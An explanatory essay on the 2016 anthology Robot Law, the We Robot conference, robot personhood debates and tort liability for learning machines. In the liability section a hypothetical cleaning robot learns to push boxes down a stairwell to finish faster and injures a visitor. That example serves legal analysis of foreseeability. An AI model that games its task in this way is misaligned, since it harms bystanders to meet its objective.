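# Robot Law (2016), the anthology edited by Ryan Calo, A. Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr

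## What is Robot Law, and what followed it?

*Robot Law* is a collection of fourteen chapters and an introduction about the legal, ethical and policy problems that robots raise. Three law professors, Ryan Calo, A. Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr, edited it, and the academic publisher Edward Elgar published it in January 2016. Its 27 authors include lawyers, engineers, philosophers and serving military officers. Most of the chapters began as papers for We Robot, an annual conference on law, policy and robotics that first met in Miami in April 2012.

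### The editors and We Robot

Froomkin, of the University of Miami, founded the conference and had written about internet law since the mid-1990s. Calo, of the University of Washington, co-directed its Tech Policy Lab when the book came out. Kerr, who has since died, held the Canada Research Chair in Ethics, Law and Technology at the University of Ottawa and also had appointments in medicine, philosophy and information studies.

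They started in 2012 because of what had happened with the internet. In Froomkin's view, cyberlaw, the law and scholarship that grew up around the internet from the 1990s, had begun too late. In GE's interview *Robot Law* (2016), he recalled that engineers had already settled the basic standards by then, and that their choices about privacy, security and domain names had legal consequences they had never imagined. The standards for robots were "not quite baked", so lawyers and policymakers could still influence them. *Robot Law, book review*, an extract from a press review on the site of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, reports that Calo and Froomkin judged robots to be roughly where the internet had been in 1988. The fear was that a small wrong decision at the beginning would do great damage once it was built into billions of machines.

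Early rules are also risky, because a legislature can lock in the wrong rule before anyone knows how people will use a machine. The conference took up this problem in 2015, when its theme was the right moment in a technology's life for regulators to step in, according to *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (net.wars, 2026), a year-by-year account by the technology writer Wendy Grossman.

The format favours argument over lecturing. Froomkin described it in March 2016 on the blog that also carried the book's launch notice, *Media Advisory* (2016). A discussant, rather than the author, summarises and criticises each paper, and the author replies briefly before the discussion opens to the audience. Several future chapters went through this process at the first meeting, including papers on affection for robots, sex robots, automated interrogation and automated law enforcement. Grossman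 also covered that meeting in Open Rights Group's *A really fancy hammer with a gun*.

### The five parts of the book

The first part, "Starting points", holds Froomkin's introduction and one chapter. In *Just Got My Advance Copy of 'Robot Law'!*, Froomkin (2016) described the introduction as a tour of the contributions and the book as an attempt at "real interdisciplinary work" that would keep lawyers and engineers talking. His premise, given in the launch notice, was that lawyers underrate how complex the technical issues are and engineers underrate how controversial the legal and philosophical ones are. In the chapter, *How should the law think about robots?*, Richards and Smart (2016), a privacy lawyer and a roboticist, warn against the "android fallacy", the mistake of treating robots as if they were people.

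Four chapters on responsibility follow, covering who should pay when a robot injures someone, how lawyers and engineers can agree on terms, and when people should hand decisions to a machine that outperforms human experts. The third part, on social and ethical meaning, is the most varied, with four chapters on how a robot should behave when riding elevators, a licence for open-source robots, sexual consent, and legal protection for robots that people grow fond of. Three chapters on law enforcement cover automated policing, an experiment in turning traffic law into code, and robot interrogators. The last part has two chapters on weapons that choose their own targets.

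### Calo and Balkin on what makes robots new

The contributors and editors did not share one definition of a robot. Richards and Smart count as a robot any constructed system that shows physical and mental agency but is not biologically alive. Froomkin told GE that software could qualify, such as a stock-trading program that detects stimuli and responds in a way that affects the real world. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), Calo used a test common among engineers, under which a robot senses its surroundings, processes what it senses, and acts on the world. By this test, a laptop with a camera is not a robot because it does not act, and neither is a remote-controlled car, because its human operator does the processing. Calo treated all three abilities as matters of degree, and was willing to count as a robot a projected figure that talks to visitors and can order them takeaway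 food.

Calo's article, which appeared the year before the book, offers the fuller case for robot law as a field of its own. It begins with the internet, which let anyone reach anyone cheaply, let people build shared spaces, and let whoever ran the network watch and steer its users. Calo traced the main disputes of cyberlaw to these qualities. Cheap connection, for example, unsettled the rules on where a plaintiff could sue. When a Pennsylvania company sued a Californian one over its website, the court held that Pennsylvania had jurisdiction because the site was "interactive", and that a "passive" site would not have been enough. Calo reasoned that robots should produce a different set of disputes because they have different qualities, of which he named three.

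The first is embodiment. Calo meant that robots combine the free movement of data with the power to do physical harm. American courts protected software makers early on by refusing damages for purely economic losses, such as lost data. Hardly anyone thinks of suing Microsoft because Word froze and destroyed a manuscript. By 1998, Congress and the courts had also limited online platforms' liability for most of what their users do. Those rules took shape when faulty code mostly caused people to lose data or money. Robots run on the same sort of code, which may have many authors and come from a corporate laboratory or a teenager's bedroom, but they can break someone's leg. A bystander also cannot judge the danger by looking, since a small difference in software may make two physically identical robots behave quite differently.

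The next concept is emergent behaviour, which is useful or harmful behaviour that a system's makers did not specify and could not predict in detail. Calo preferred the term to "autonomy" and noted that many roboticists regard such behaviour as a gold standard. It is awkward for lawyers because an injured person who sues for carelessness must usually show that the defendant could have anticipated that kind of harm.

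Calo's remaining quality is "social valence", the tendency of people to respond to robots as social actors. Soldiers have sometimes put themselves in danger to save a military robot. In Calo's legal example, a vandal attacks a humanlike robot but injures a person instead. A court might reasonably treat the vandal as having meant to hurt a person, but it would not if the vandal had attacked a wall.

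Balkin (2015), a constitutional lawyer at Yale, replied in *The Path of Robotics Law*. He praised this account but rejected its foundation, arguing that technologies have no essential qualities that lawyers can identify in advance, because people keep finding new uses for them. Thirty years earlier, an observer might have said that the essence of a mobile phone was making calls away from home. In 1991 the internet seemed to be about crossing borders and anonymous speech. By 1999 people worried more about filtering and surveillance, and by the mid-2000s the internet's most prominent feature was how easily people could use it to organise large groups. On this view, Calo's list of the internet's qualities was a product of hindsight.

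Balkin then applied the point to physical harm, arguing that lawyers notice robots can injure people because judges had earlier chosen to limit liability for economic loss. The novelty therefore comes from how the machine interacts with existing legal rules. Balkin also declined to separate robots sharply from artificial intelligence (AI) agents that exist only as software. Automated trading can destabilise a securities market, and people can grow as fond of a talking program as of a moving machine. Balkin proposed replacing social valence with the "substitution effect", in which people let robots and AI agents stand in for humans or animals, but only for certain purposes and often opportunistically. For example, owners will claim credit for a system's inventions but blame its unpredictability when it does damage.

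Calo and Balkin were closer than the word "essential" suggests. Both preferred the term "emergence" to "autonomy", and both thought the law should, for now, divide rights and duties only among human beings. Calo's definition already ran along a continuum that included some virtual objects. They still disagreed about whether bodily injury should mark the boundary of the field. Calo had a good argument based on American liability rules as they stood in 2015. But courts and legislatures can change those rules, and a boundary based on them would then have to change too, which favours Balkin.

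### Reception

Sousa e Silva's review *Robot Law* (2016), in the law journal SCRIPTed, called the book "undoubtedly a most important contribution" to a field in its infancy. The review mostly describes the book chapter by chapter, but it also makes some useful corrections. Other books had come first, including Ugo Pagallo's *The Laws of Robots* (2013) and, in French, Alain and Jérémy Bensoussan's *Droit des robots* (2015), so the publisher's phrase "field-defining" is somewhat exaggerated. Some of the chapters had already appeared elsewhere. Sousa e Silva also noticed a "curious relationship" between the opening chapter's warning about the android fallacy and Kate Darling's later chapter on protecting social robots, and observed that the liability chapters cover only human responsibility.

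The other praise came from less independent sources. The Stanford centre that reposted the press review counted Calo among its affiliate scholars. The publisher's page includes endorsements from the ethicist Wendell Wallach, who wrote that the volume established robot law as a field, and the philosopher Patrick Lin, who made a prediction about the courts.

### From robots to algorithms

We Robot continued after the book and gradually turned towards software. At the first meeting William Smart, the roboticist who co-wrote the opening chapter, had called a robot a "really, really fancy hammer" and distinguished it from disembodied software by saying that an iPad could not stab anyone in bed. By 2019, according to Grossman's net.wars, the more immediate danger seemed to be AI, "the pile of math that does some stuff". In 2022 speakers were calling robots "sociotechnical systems", a phrase that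 includes the people around the machine. In 2023 attendees tried to design a drone delivery service and struggled to find any advantage over cycle couriers. These are one attendee's impressions, as Grossman herself stresses, but they fit the later programmes.

We Robot's organisers skipped 2024 to return to an April date. The 2025 meeting, in Windsor, Ontario, focused on imbalances of power in current AI systems. The conference moved to Berlin in April 2026. The programme for We Robot (2026) still included papers on robot ownership and on social robots in Japan, alongside papers on negligence in AI agents, audits of AI systems, large language models in legal reasoning, and synthetic voices. Four of the eight discussants had written for or edited *Robot Law*, and seven of the book's authors and editors sat on the programme committee. Oxford will host the fifteenth meeting in April 2027, according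 to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *We Robot 2027*.

The sequel, *Robot Law: Volume II* (Calo, Froomkin and Thomasen, 2025), appeared in May 2025 with eleven chapters, none from the first volume. Kristen Thomasen, who replaced Kerr as third editor, wrote the first volume's chapter on interrogation. Kerr co-wrote two chapters in the sequel, one on AI that outperforms doctors and one on whether AI can be an author. Other chapters cover free speech and artificial intelligence, and platform algorithms that harm marginalised communities. The publisher's abstract highlights "communicative or expressive harm", which can occur without a physical machine.

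Three chapter titles in the second volume contain "AI" or "artificial intelligence", while none in the first do. The second volume also drops the part on war. It still covers machines with bodies, in chapters on drones, robot referees and the people who take the blame when automation fails, so the change is one of emphasis. Balkin had expected the line between robots and AI to blur in this way. The shift began well before 2025. The programme for the 2016 conference, which Froomkin posted online, lists papers on speech rights for AI and on blame in automated systems, and their authors have chapters on those subjects in Volume II. Madeleine Elish's paper on blame was scheduled for the morning of 1 April 2016, a few hours before the launch party for the first volume.

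### Citations, handbooks and courts

The University of Miami's repository page for *Robot Law* (Froomkin and Calo, 2016) showed 57 citations to the book in February 2026. In March, Washington University's page for the chapter by Richards and Smart showed 68 Scopus citations to that chapter. The indexes count citations to the book and the chapter separately, which is why the chapter can have more. The figure of 57 therefore understates how much scholars have used the collection, but adding the two figures could count some citing works twice.

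Some of that use comes from the editors. In *Robots as Legal Metaphors* (2016), Calo cites the chapters by Darling and by Richards and Smart, and disputes the assumption that a programmed machine cannot behave spontaneously. Froomkin contributed a chapter, *Issues in robot law and policy* (2023), to a research handbook from the publisher of *Robot Law*. A Cambridge handbook opens with Barfield, Weng and Pagallo's *Introduction to the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction* (2024), which covers humanlike robots and the people who treat them as human, a subject *Robot Law* also took up. The later work shares subjects and people with *Robot Law*, but this does not establish that the anthology shaped it, particularly as Pagallo had published on the subject three years before the anthology appeared.

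In endorsing the book, Lin wrote that it would be surprising if any robotics case "in the next decade or so" failed to refer to it. Calo's research gives some idea of how judges view robots. Calo searched the legal database Westlaw for case summaries containing the word "robot" and studied those in which judges applied it to people. In these opinions, a robot is a thing without discretion. A judge must not be one, and a witness who sounds like one is not to be trusted. In *Robots in American Law*, Calo (2016) concluded that jurists on the whole held poor and increasingly outdated views of the technology.

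Two general web searches on 6 December 2026 found no court opinions that cite the book or its first chapter. Neither search covered a case-law database, so such opinions may well exist, but the results give no support to the idea that the book became a routine reference in robotics cases. Citations would also be an imperfect guide to influence, because a judge can cite a chapter for a conclusion reached on other grounds, and a lawyer who has read the book can affect a ruling that never mentions it.

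## Is a robot only a tool, or could it deserve protection or personhood?

In *On Robot & AI Personhood* (2022), Froomkin described robots of every type as chattels, or movable property, under the law of the United States and, as far as he knew, everywhere else. The one possible exception was Saudi Arabia, which gave "citizenship" to a humanoid robot called Sophia in 2017, a step he attributed to publicity. In *Robot Law*, Richards and Smart urge lawyers to keep regarding robots as tools. Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, agrees in her chapter that today's robots feel nothing, but argues that there may still be reasons to protect some of them from abuse.

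### Metaphors and the android fallacy

Richards and Smart's definition of a robot covers robotic vacuum cleaners, factory machines and driverless cars. It excludes a program that only produces text on a screen, because such a program has no physical agency. The definition depends on what a machine does and ignores its appearance.

They next argue that metaphors can decide cases, because judges usually deal with a new technology by comparing it to something for which they already have rules. Burkert (2014), in *About Fallacies*, picks out their example from cyberlaw, which is wiretapping under the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that limits searches. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), federal agents had tapped suspects' telephone lines without entering their property. The Supreme Court's majority thought of a search as a physical intrusion, and so found that there had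 been no search. Justice Brandeis, dissenting, reached the opposite conclusion by comparing a telephone call to a sealed letter, which officials could not open without a warrant. The Court abandoned the majority's approach only in 1967, in *Katz v. United States*, a case about a listening device on the outside of a phone booth.

Burkert noticed that Richards and Smart hardly discuss any specific legal problems with robots, and thought this was the merit of their work. The article examines the available metaphors before courts have settled on one.

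The tempting metaphor for a robot is a person. Richards and Smart observe that even roboticists call cameras "eyes" and say that a robot is "scared" of an obstacle. Robots' behaviour also encourages the metaphor. Smart told Open Rights Group in 2012 that a robot's sensors can register a half-degree change in temperature or a slight change in the light, so the robot may react differently to two situations that look identical to us. It then seems capricious, and people may commit the android fallacy by crediting it with the moral agency that legal guilt requires.

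Sousa e Silva recounts the chapter's main example, in which two driverless cars have the same sensors and software, but one has its controls hidden in the bodywork and the other has a humanoid chauffeur at the wheel. Each car fails to brake and hits a cyclist. With the first car, a court will naturally look to the manufacturer. With the second, a judge or jury might see a driver who made a bad decision, and treat the manufacturer more leniently. But the manufacturer designed and sold both systems, the same fault caused both crashes, and the cyclists have the same injuries. If the chauffeur reduced liability, any carmaker could protect itself from lawsuits by installing one.

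The chauffeur should matter in only one situation. If a cyclist rode out because the android seemed to be looking at them, its humanlike design helped cause the crash. That is a reason to hold the manufacturer more liable, because it chose the design.

Richards and Smart conclude that robots "are, and for many years will remain, tools", a sentence Froomkin quoted with approval in 2022. A group of British experts had reached a similar view in 2010. Their *Principles of robotics*, published by the UK research funding council EPSRC, states that "humans, not robots, are responsible agents". In another chapter of the book, Millar and Kerr object to the word "tool".

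### Darling's case for protecting social robots

*Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (Darling, 2012) is an essay based on the conference paper that became Darling's chapter. Her argument begins with the human tendency to project feelings onto machines, especially social robots, which engineers design to engage people socially. Owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, reported taking it out of the room while they changed clothes so that it would not "watch" them. People can react this way even to robots that aren't cute. When the US military tested a six-legged robot that cleared landmines by stepping on them, losing a leg each time, the colonel in charge stopped the exercise because he found it inhumane.

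Knowing how the robot works does not remove the feeling. Cynthia Breazeal, who built the expressive robot Kismet, reported "a sharp sense of loss" when she had to part with it. Darling draws on the psychologist Sherry Turkle, who argues that a child can choose whether to imagine that a doll needs comfort, but that the response to a robot that demands attention is less voluntary.

Darling then argues that laws against animal cruelty often follow human sympathies more closely than they follow biology. Many Americans object to killing horses for meat but eat beef, though no biological difference between horses and cows justifies this. Early campaigns to save the whales attracted little interest until the public heard recordings of whale songs. If attachment helps explain why people protect horses and whales, it could also lead them to protect robots.

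This works better as an explanation of animal law than as a justification for robot law, because a horse can suffer, however selective people are about which animals they care for. Darling anticipates the objection and offers other reasons for protection. Parents stop a toddler from kicking a robotic pet partly because the child might go on to kick a cat or another child. A law could apply the same lesson more widely. It could also spare a child the distress of watching older children "torture" a robot that the child loves. For adults, Darling extends to robots Immanuel Kant's argument that people who treat animals inhumanely become inhumane. Finally, lawmakers might respond to public feeling. Videos of people abusing Pleo, a robotic dinosaur, had already drawn furious comments as well as laughter.

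Darling stopped short of calling for legislation. A statute would have to define "social robot", and her own trial definition, which covers only machines designed for social interaction, would leave out the mine-clearing robot. Protection would also limit what owners could do with their property and might discourage research. In passages of the original paper quoted in barnoldlaw's *Silicon Rights* (2012), she added that companies might exploit people's attachment to robots, and that legal protection could speed up sales by making robots more valuable. The British principles include a warning about this kind of exploitation, in which a manufacturer claims that a beloved robot toy has "needs" that cost its owner money.

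### Does cruelty to robots lead to cruelty to people?

The weakest part of Darling's case is the link between abusing robots and harming people. She suggests that abuse might make a person crueller, but also that it might show the person was already cruel. Zuckerman (2013), in *Kate Darling on robot ethics*, reports that a woman once told Darling she would have no problem torturing a robot and asked whether this made her a bad person, and Darling said yes.

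Limited evidence suggests that people's behaviour towards robots reveals something about their character. In a 2015 experiment, Darling, Palash Nandy and Breazeal asked people to strike a small robotic toy and measured how long they hesitated. People who scored high on empathic concern, a standard measure of sympathy for others, hesitated more, and the relationship was stronger when the experimenters had given the robot a backstory. The experiment did not measure violence towards people, so it does not show that those who hesitate to hit a toy are gentler with people. Even a reliable sign of bad character would be a doubtful basis for a criminal law. At Darling's 2013 talk, Tim Davies of Harvard's Berkman Center pointed out that the law generally forbids acts because of their consequences.

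The claim that abusing robots makes people crueller has less support. In 2022, Froomkin treated it as a hypothesis that would provide "strong grounds" for a ban if researchers confirmed it. The philosopher Paula Sweeney (2022) examined several arguments for restricting violence towards robots and found little evidence that it harms society. *Could social robots make us kinder or crueller to humans and animals*, which focuses on robot animals, is more sympathetic to Darling and finds some reason to expect a causal effect. It also discusses a reply by Johnson and Verdicchio, who think the comparison with animals fails because robots are not sentient. Someone who tortures a dog has to ignore its pain, but someone who smashes a robot may know that it feels none.

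To test the claim properly, researchers would have to follow people who abuse robots and compare their later conduct with that of similar people who do not. None of these works reports such a study, so the causal claim is unproven and too weak to justify criminal penalties. Darling's point about onlookers is stronger because the child's distress is immediate, but it supports only a narrow rule about abuse in front of others, not punishment for breaking one's own robot in private.

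### Protection without personhood

If a legislature banned the torture of social robots, the robots would still be property, as dogs are. A dog's owner may not torture it but may sell it, and the dog cannot own a house or bring a lawsuit. The ban would give people a new duty without giving robots the powers of a legal person.

Froomkin thinks it useful to say that a robot has a "right" not to be harmed if everyone, including its owner, has a duty not to harm it. He relies on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, for whom every duty owed to someone matches a right that they hold. He concedes that Hohfeld would probably have called rights for property a category error. One could equally say that people owe the duty to the public, but the rule would be the same, and it is far narrower than personhood.

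Darling does not commit the android fallacy in its main form, because she writes about how people react to robots and never claims that robots feel pain or make moral choices. The charge that she regulates by appearance is more serious, since two robots with identical software could receive different protection if only one had a face. But appearance can be part of a robot's function. A social robot, unlike a toaster, is meant to engage people, and its face helps it do so. By contrast, Richards and Smart object to the chauffeur because it contributes nothing to the driving.

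A judge who grows used to describing robots as victims of abuse might later find it easier to describe them as culprits too. A statute could reduce this risk by stating that it protects people's interests and leaves liability unchanged.

### Sex robots and elevators

Sinziana Gutiu's chapter, *The roboticization of consent* (2016), also depends on what people learn from machines that resemble humans. It considers sex robots that look female and are used by heterosexual men. As the philosopher John Danaher explains her reasoning in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the robot looks like a woman but cannot refuse, so its user never has to communicate, compromise or seek consent. Gutiu expects this to reinforce the idea that women are always available, undermine efforts to reform rape law, and make some users more isolated. She would regulate the robots' design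 and widen rights to sue rather than ban them, so that someone whose marriage broke down over a sex robot might claim damages from its manufacturer.

Danaher accepts much of the point about symbolism and suggests that designers could make robots actively signal consent. He doubts the predictions of harm, because few people use the technology and the causal chain from use to harm is long. Suk Gersen (2019), in *Sex Lex Machina*, raises the opposite possibility, that these robots might be a safe outlet for people who would otherwise harm others. Both predictions, like Darling's claim about cruelty, need evidence about behaviour.

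AJung Moon and colleagues took a more practical approach to robot manners by asking people. Their chapter grew out of a project in which a delivery robot reaches an elevator that it cannot safely share with a person. *What should a robot do?* (Moon, 2014) describes a pilot survey in which eight people considered twelve versions of this situation. The versions varied by whether the robot's mail was urgent, whether the person was waiting or already inside, and whether the person had free hands, a heavy load or a wheelchair. Respondents ranked four responses. The robot could give way, do nothing, ask the person to get out, or explain its errand and ask whether the person was in a hurry.

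For urgent mail, respondents preferred the robot to explain and ask, and thought doing nothing was the worst choice. For ordinary mail, they preferred it to give way and thought refusing was worst. The team used these rankings to train a real robot, a PR2, rewarding the software when it picked the most popular response. Moon concluded that ethical behaviour depends heavily on context, but only urgency changed the preferred response in these results, and even the wheelchair made no difference. With only eight respondents, the study shows that the method can work but can't establish what the public wants.

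### Electronic persons

Sousa e Silva observed that if the law ever recognised robots as persons, it might also hold them liable. The liability chapters of *Robot Law* never treat the robot as a defendant.

In February 2017, a year after the book appeared, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. This was one of several options for dealing with damage by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. In April 2018, more than 150 experts signed an open letter that called the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", as Euronews (2018) reported. *Tool or Colleague*, an essay against AI personhood, puts the eventual number of signatories in the hundreds. The Commission never proposed the new status. By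 October 2020 the Parliament had changed course, stating in a resolution on civil liability that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

The best argument for electronic persons is that they could make it easier to assign responsibility for harm, which doesn't depend on robots having minds. Responsibility is difficult to assign when many people contribute to an autonomous system, which may also learn to do things that none of them could foresee. Oxford Law Blogs' *Robots' Legal Personality* (2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that might be liable in place of its owner or driver, and might then also need the power to own property and make contracts. The barrister Jacob Turner supports this kind of personality as a possible way around the problem, and considers registration and the ability to hold assets useful features. An injured person would then have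 one identifiable defendant with money. Companies are the obvious precedent, since they are legal persons even though nobody thinks they are conscious.

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, replies that companies are groups of humans, whereas an electronic person could shield the humans behind it from liability. A carmaker could tell victims to sue the car, which might own nothing. Lawmakers could require every robot to hold enough money to pay claims, but compulsory insurance would also cover those claims without creating a new legal person. Froomkin adds that if someone needs a legal entity to make contracts, a company can already own the robot. These replies defeat the practical argument for now, but it would hold again if autonomous systems began to cause harm that no owner, insurer or manufacturer could reasonably cover.

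Another argument for personhood is that a machine might deserve it. On this view, if a robot were conscious, refusing to recognise it as a person would repeat the earlier exclusion of slaves and women. Chesterman accepts that discovering a conscious machine should reopen the question, but he sees no evidence of consciousness in any present system and warns against mistaking fluent speech for experience. Greater capability alone would not be enough evidence, because a machine could outperform people at every task and still experience nothing.

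Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk reject the question, arguing that robots are not the kind of thing to which anyone could grant or deny rights. Froomkin called their 2020 paper, *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead*, a "full-throated denunciation" of robot rights. According to a statement of this position on the blog barnoldlaw (2025), being human means having a lived, bodily experience within social practices. Artefacts are part of that life but have no such life of their own, so calling robots slaves makes no more sense than calling them citizens. Birhane and van Dijk also think the debate distracts from the people AI already harms through biased systems, exploited labour and lost privacy. That concern is sound whatever one thinks of robot minds. Their philosophical claim is harder to accept in full, because it seems to exclude machine consciousness by definition instead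 of saying what would count as evidence for it.

The android fallacy remains part of this debate. In *I, Robot?*, a chapter in Barfield, Weng and Pagallo's Cambridge handbook, Chesterman (2024) argues that science fiction distorts discussions of personhood because it leads people to imagine AI as humanoid and about as clever as a human. Another criticism of robot law scholarship as a whole, including Richards and Smart, is that lawyers have inherited from Karel Čapek's and Isaac Asimov's stories the picture of a robot as a single body, clearly separate from people. Real systems are often spread across devices and mixed with human decisions. If one remote program speaks through ten thousand companion robots, it is unclear whether there would be one electronic person or ten thousand. This is a serious difficulty for personhood, but it matters less for Darling's proposal, which protects the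 particular object that people can see and care about.

Some American states have passed laws against AI personhood. In 2022, Idaho's legislature ruled out personhood for AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would also declare AI systems non-sentient and prohibit marriage to them. These measures are policy choices and cannot settle whether a machine is conscious. They also might not apply to a robot or AI that owned itself through a company, because the legal person would be the company. Froomkin cites work by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern on how such self-ownership might be possible with no people in the chain of ownership.

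## Who is responsible when a robot causes harm or outperforms an expert?

Tort law requires a person who wrongfully injures another to pay compensation. Under negligence, people pay for injuries they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Under product liability, manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries their defective products cause. Under strict liability, which traditionally covers unusually dangerous activities such as keeping wild animals or using explosives, defendants pay even without proof of carelessness. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, doubts that robots belong in that group, because some should be safer than the people they replace.

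American lawyers often call product liability "strict." Casey considers the label misleading for claims about a product's design, because the injured person must still show fault (*Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, 2019). Contributors to *Robot Law* disagree about whether these rules can work for machines that learn.

### Hubbard and Karnow on foreseeability

Patrick Hubbard, a tort professor at the University of South Carolina, argues in his chapter that the American liability system is fair and efficient and does not hold back innovation. According to Sousa e Silva's review of *Robot Law*, Hubbard expects manufacturers to pay for more accidents as robots take over more of the dangerous work, such as driving. He also expects injured people to have trouble gathering evidence when robots learn and interact with other machines. Designers could help by making robots record what they do, though the recordings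 might intrude on privacy. Hubbard sees these as adjustments to the existing system and opposes fundamental change.

The evidence problem came up when his draft was discussed at We Robot. According to Blackman's (2012) notes, *Regulation of Liability For Risks of Physical Injury From “Sophisticated Robots”*, the discussant, Samir Chopra, raised the case of an injury caused by the combined behaviour of several robots. The victim would have to show which design was defective, and the court would have to divide the fault among the suppliers of many components.

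Curtis Karnow, a California judge, is more pessimistic. He calls a robot autonomous only if it generates its own heuristics, or problem-solving rules, through learning. The drones of the time did not qualify. In the abstract of his chapter, *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence*, Karnow (2013) concludes that negligence and strict liability are probably insufficient to make the sellers or users of autonomous robots pay. Both depend on foreseeability, or whether a reasonable person could have anticipated the kind of harm that occurred. If a robot invents its methods after leaving the factory, its maker can plausibly say that nobody could have anticipated them.

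Suppose a cleaning robot in an office block learns that it finishes sooner if it pushes boxes down the stairwell, and a box breaks a visitor's leg. On Hubbard's view, the visitor's lawyer can use the robot's records to reconstruct the accident and argue that the design was defective. The manufacturer should have included a safeguard if a cheap one would have kept the robot from pushing things near stairs. On Karnow's view, the manufacturer has a good defence, because its programmers didn't write the stairwell rule and its testers never saw the robot use it. The visitor may get nothing, since the building's owner knew even less about how the robot behaved.

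The result depends on how broadly the court describes the harm. Most people could foresee that a heavy machine that moves objects might hit someone, but few would predict that it would treat a stairwell as a bin. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects injured people to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to emphasise the strange chain of events.

American law offers some support to both sides. Most state courts decide whether a defendant was careless without considering whether the exact injury was foreseeable. Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because they created the same risks. Courts look more closely at the particular injury when they decide proximate cause, which is whether the harm is connected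 closely enough to the carelessness. A claim can fail at that stage if the chain of events was too unexpected.

Hubbard therefore has the better argument about the stairwell, where a sensible precaution was available. Karnow's worry is more serious if the manufacturer tested the robot thoroughly and installed every reasonable safeguard, but the robot still found a harmful method. The visitor would then get no compensation under negligence law, as after other accidents that are nobody's fault.

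Karnow's remedy is to give robots common sense, meaning the general knowledge, intuitions and beliefs that most people in a culture hold at a given time. He thinks robots should also be able to acquire new beliefs and check and correct them. A robot that knew people use stairs, and that falling boxes hurt them, would probably have left the stairwell alone. He adds that people will get better at predicting robots as they spend more time with them.

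Giving robots common sense might prevent accidents, but it does not settle who pays for those that still happen. It could also strengthen Hubbard's position, because once manufacturers can install common sense at a reasonable cost, a robot without it starts to look defectively designed.

Some of the disagreement comes from vocabulary. In his chapter, Bryant Walker Smith wants lawyers and engineers to share definitions of basic concepts such as systems, uses and users. Hubbard and Karnow, for example, define "autonomy" differently. *Sophisticated Robots* (Hubbard 2014), a longer article that grew out of the same conference paper as his chapter, uses the word for a machine's ability to respond to outside input with independent physical motion. Hubbard's account of robots is broad enough to include cruise control, which Karnow's definition of autonomy would exclude. A jury told only that a machine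 was "autonomous" would not know whether its maker could have predicted what it did.

### Later answers to the problem of unpredictability

Huberman cites Karnow's chapter on both autonomy and foreseeability, so the book's influence is documented here. He accepts that blameless victims could bear the costs of unpredictable behaviour, and proposes to extend vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. Whoever deployed the machine would pay for wrongful harm it caused in the course of its deployment. The machine would be a legal agent but not a legal person, so it would need no assets of its own. If a cleaning company had sent the robot to the office block, the visitor could sue the company without showing that any of its staff had been careless.

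Casey thinks such reforms are unnecessary. He argues that courts can infer fault from circumstantial evidence, so an injured person does not have to find the faulty line of code. The old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") already allows this for some unexplained accidents. Robots should make the inference easier because they keep detailed records. Hubbard's chapter makes a similar point about recording, though Casey cites Hubbard's 2014 article rather than the chapter.

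Casey's main example is a crash in San Francisco in December 2017. A self-driving car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, began to change lanes at twelve miles per hour, then returned to its original lane and clipped a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson. The police blamed Nilsson for overtaking unsafely. In January 2018 he sued General Motors, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. Casey believes this was probably the first such accusation in an American court filing. The company settled later that year, so no court ruled on the theory.

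The lawsuit looks much like any other dispute about a lane change, which supports Casey's argument. People can compare the car's records with how a careful driver behaves. They have no such standard for a new kind of machine doing a job that people have never done, so an accident may be weaker evidence of fault. The approach also depends on courts making the manufacturer hand over the records, since it will usually hold them.

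Abungu attributes unpredictability to developers' own "abstraction choices", meaning that they choose designs that perform well over designs that people can interpret, and deliberately give up direct control. He argues that it would be unfair to let them escape liability because of a risk they engineered.

Most of Abungu's proposed reforms concern duty, the stage at which a judge decides whether the defendant owed the injured person an obligation to take care. If the judge finds the harm unforeseeable, the jury never considers whether the developer was careless. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from this stage, but most states have not. Where it remains, Abungu would have judges accept that injuries by autonomous agents are foreseeable as a general category, whether they result from malfunction, misuse or misalignment, in which a system acts against human intentions. Juries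 would still examine the facts when deciding carelessness and proximate cause.

This is a good reason not to accept surprise as a complete defence, but it does not prove carelessness, since an uninterpretable design may be much safer than any alternative. The developer of a diagnostic system that saves many lives could reasonably choose accuracy over interpretability. Abungu leaves room for that argument at the later stages, so some of the victims Karnow describes would still lose their cases.

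### Immunity, insurance and European law

In her chapter, Diana Marina Cooper proposes giving certain legal immunities to manufacturers of open robots, whose hardware or software other people can modify. The immunities would be similar to those of internet service providers. A manufacturer cannot control every program that strangers write for an open robot, and might sell a closed one instead for fear of lawsuits. Cooper would also require owners to buy insurance, and she drafted an "Ethical Robot Licence" to deal with harmful uses.

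The immunity idea comes from Calo, who favoured limited immunity in the ABA Journal, modelled on section 230, the American law that shields online platforms. He feared that legal uncertainty and "a couple of bad incidents involving sympathetic plaintiffs" could slow the development of robots. Expectations for the industry were high at the time. Calo (2011) cited Honda's prediction, which proved wrong, that it would sell as many robots as cars by 2020.

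Hubbard's 2014 article treats immunity as a subsidy for innovation and finds that existing law has not unduly hindered robotics. Cooper's insurance requirement would give victims a source of compensation, which answers one objection to immunity. But an immune manufacturer would have less reason to spend money on safety, and owners would pay for its mistakes through their premiums. The case for immunity is therefore stronger when third-party software causes the injury than when the robot was defective from the start.

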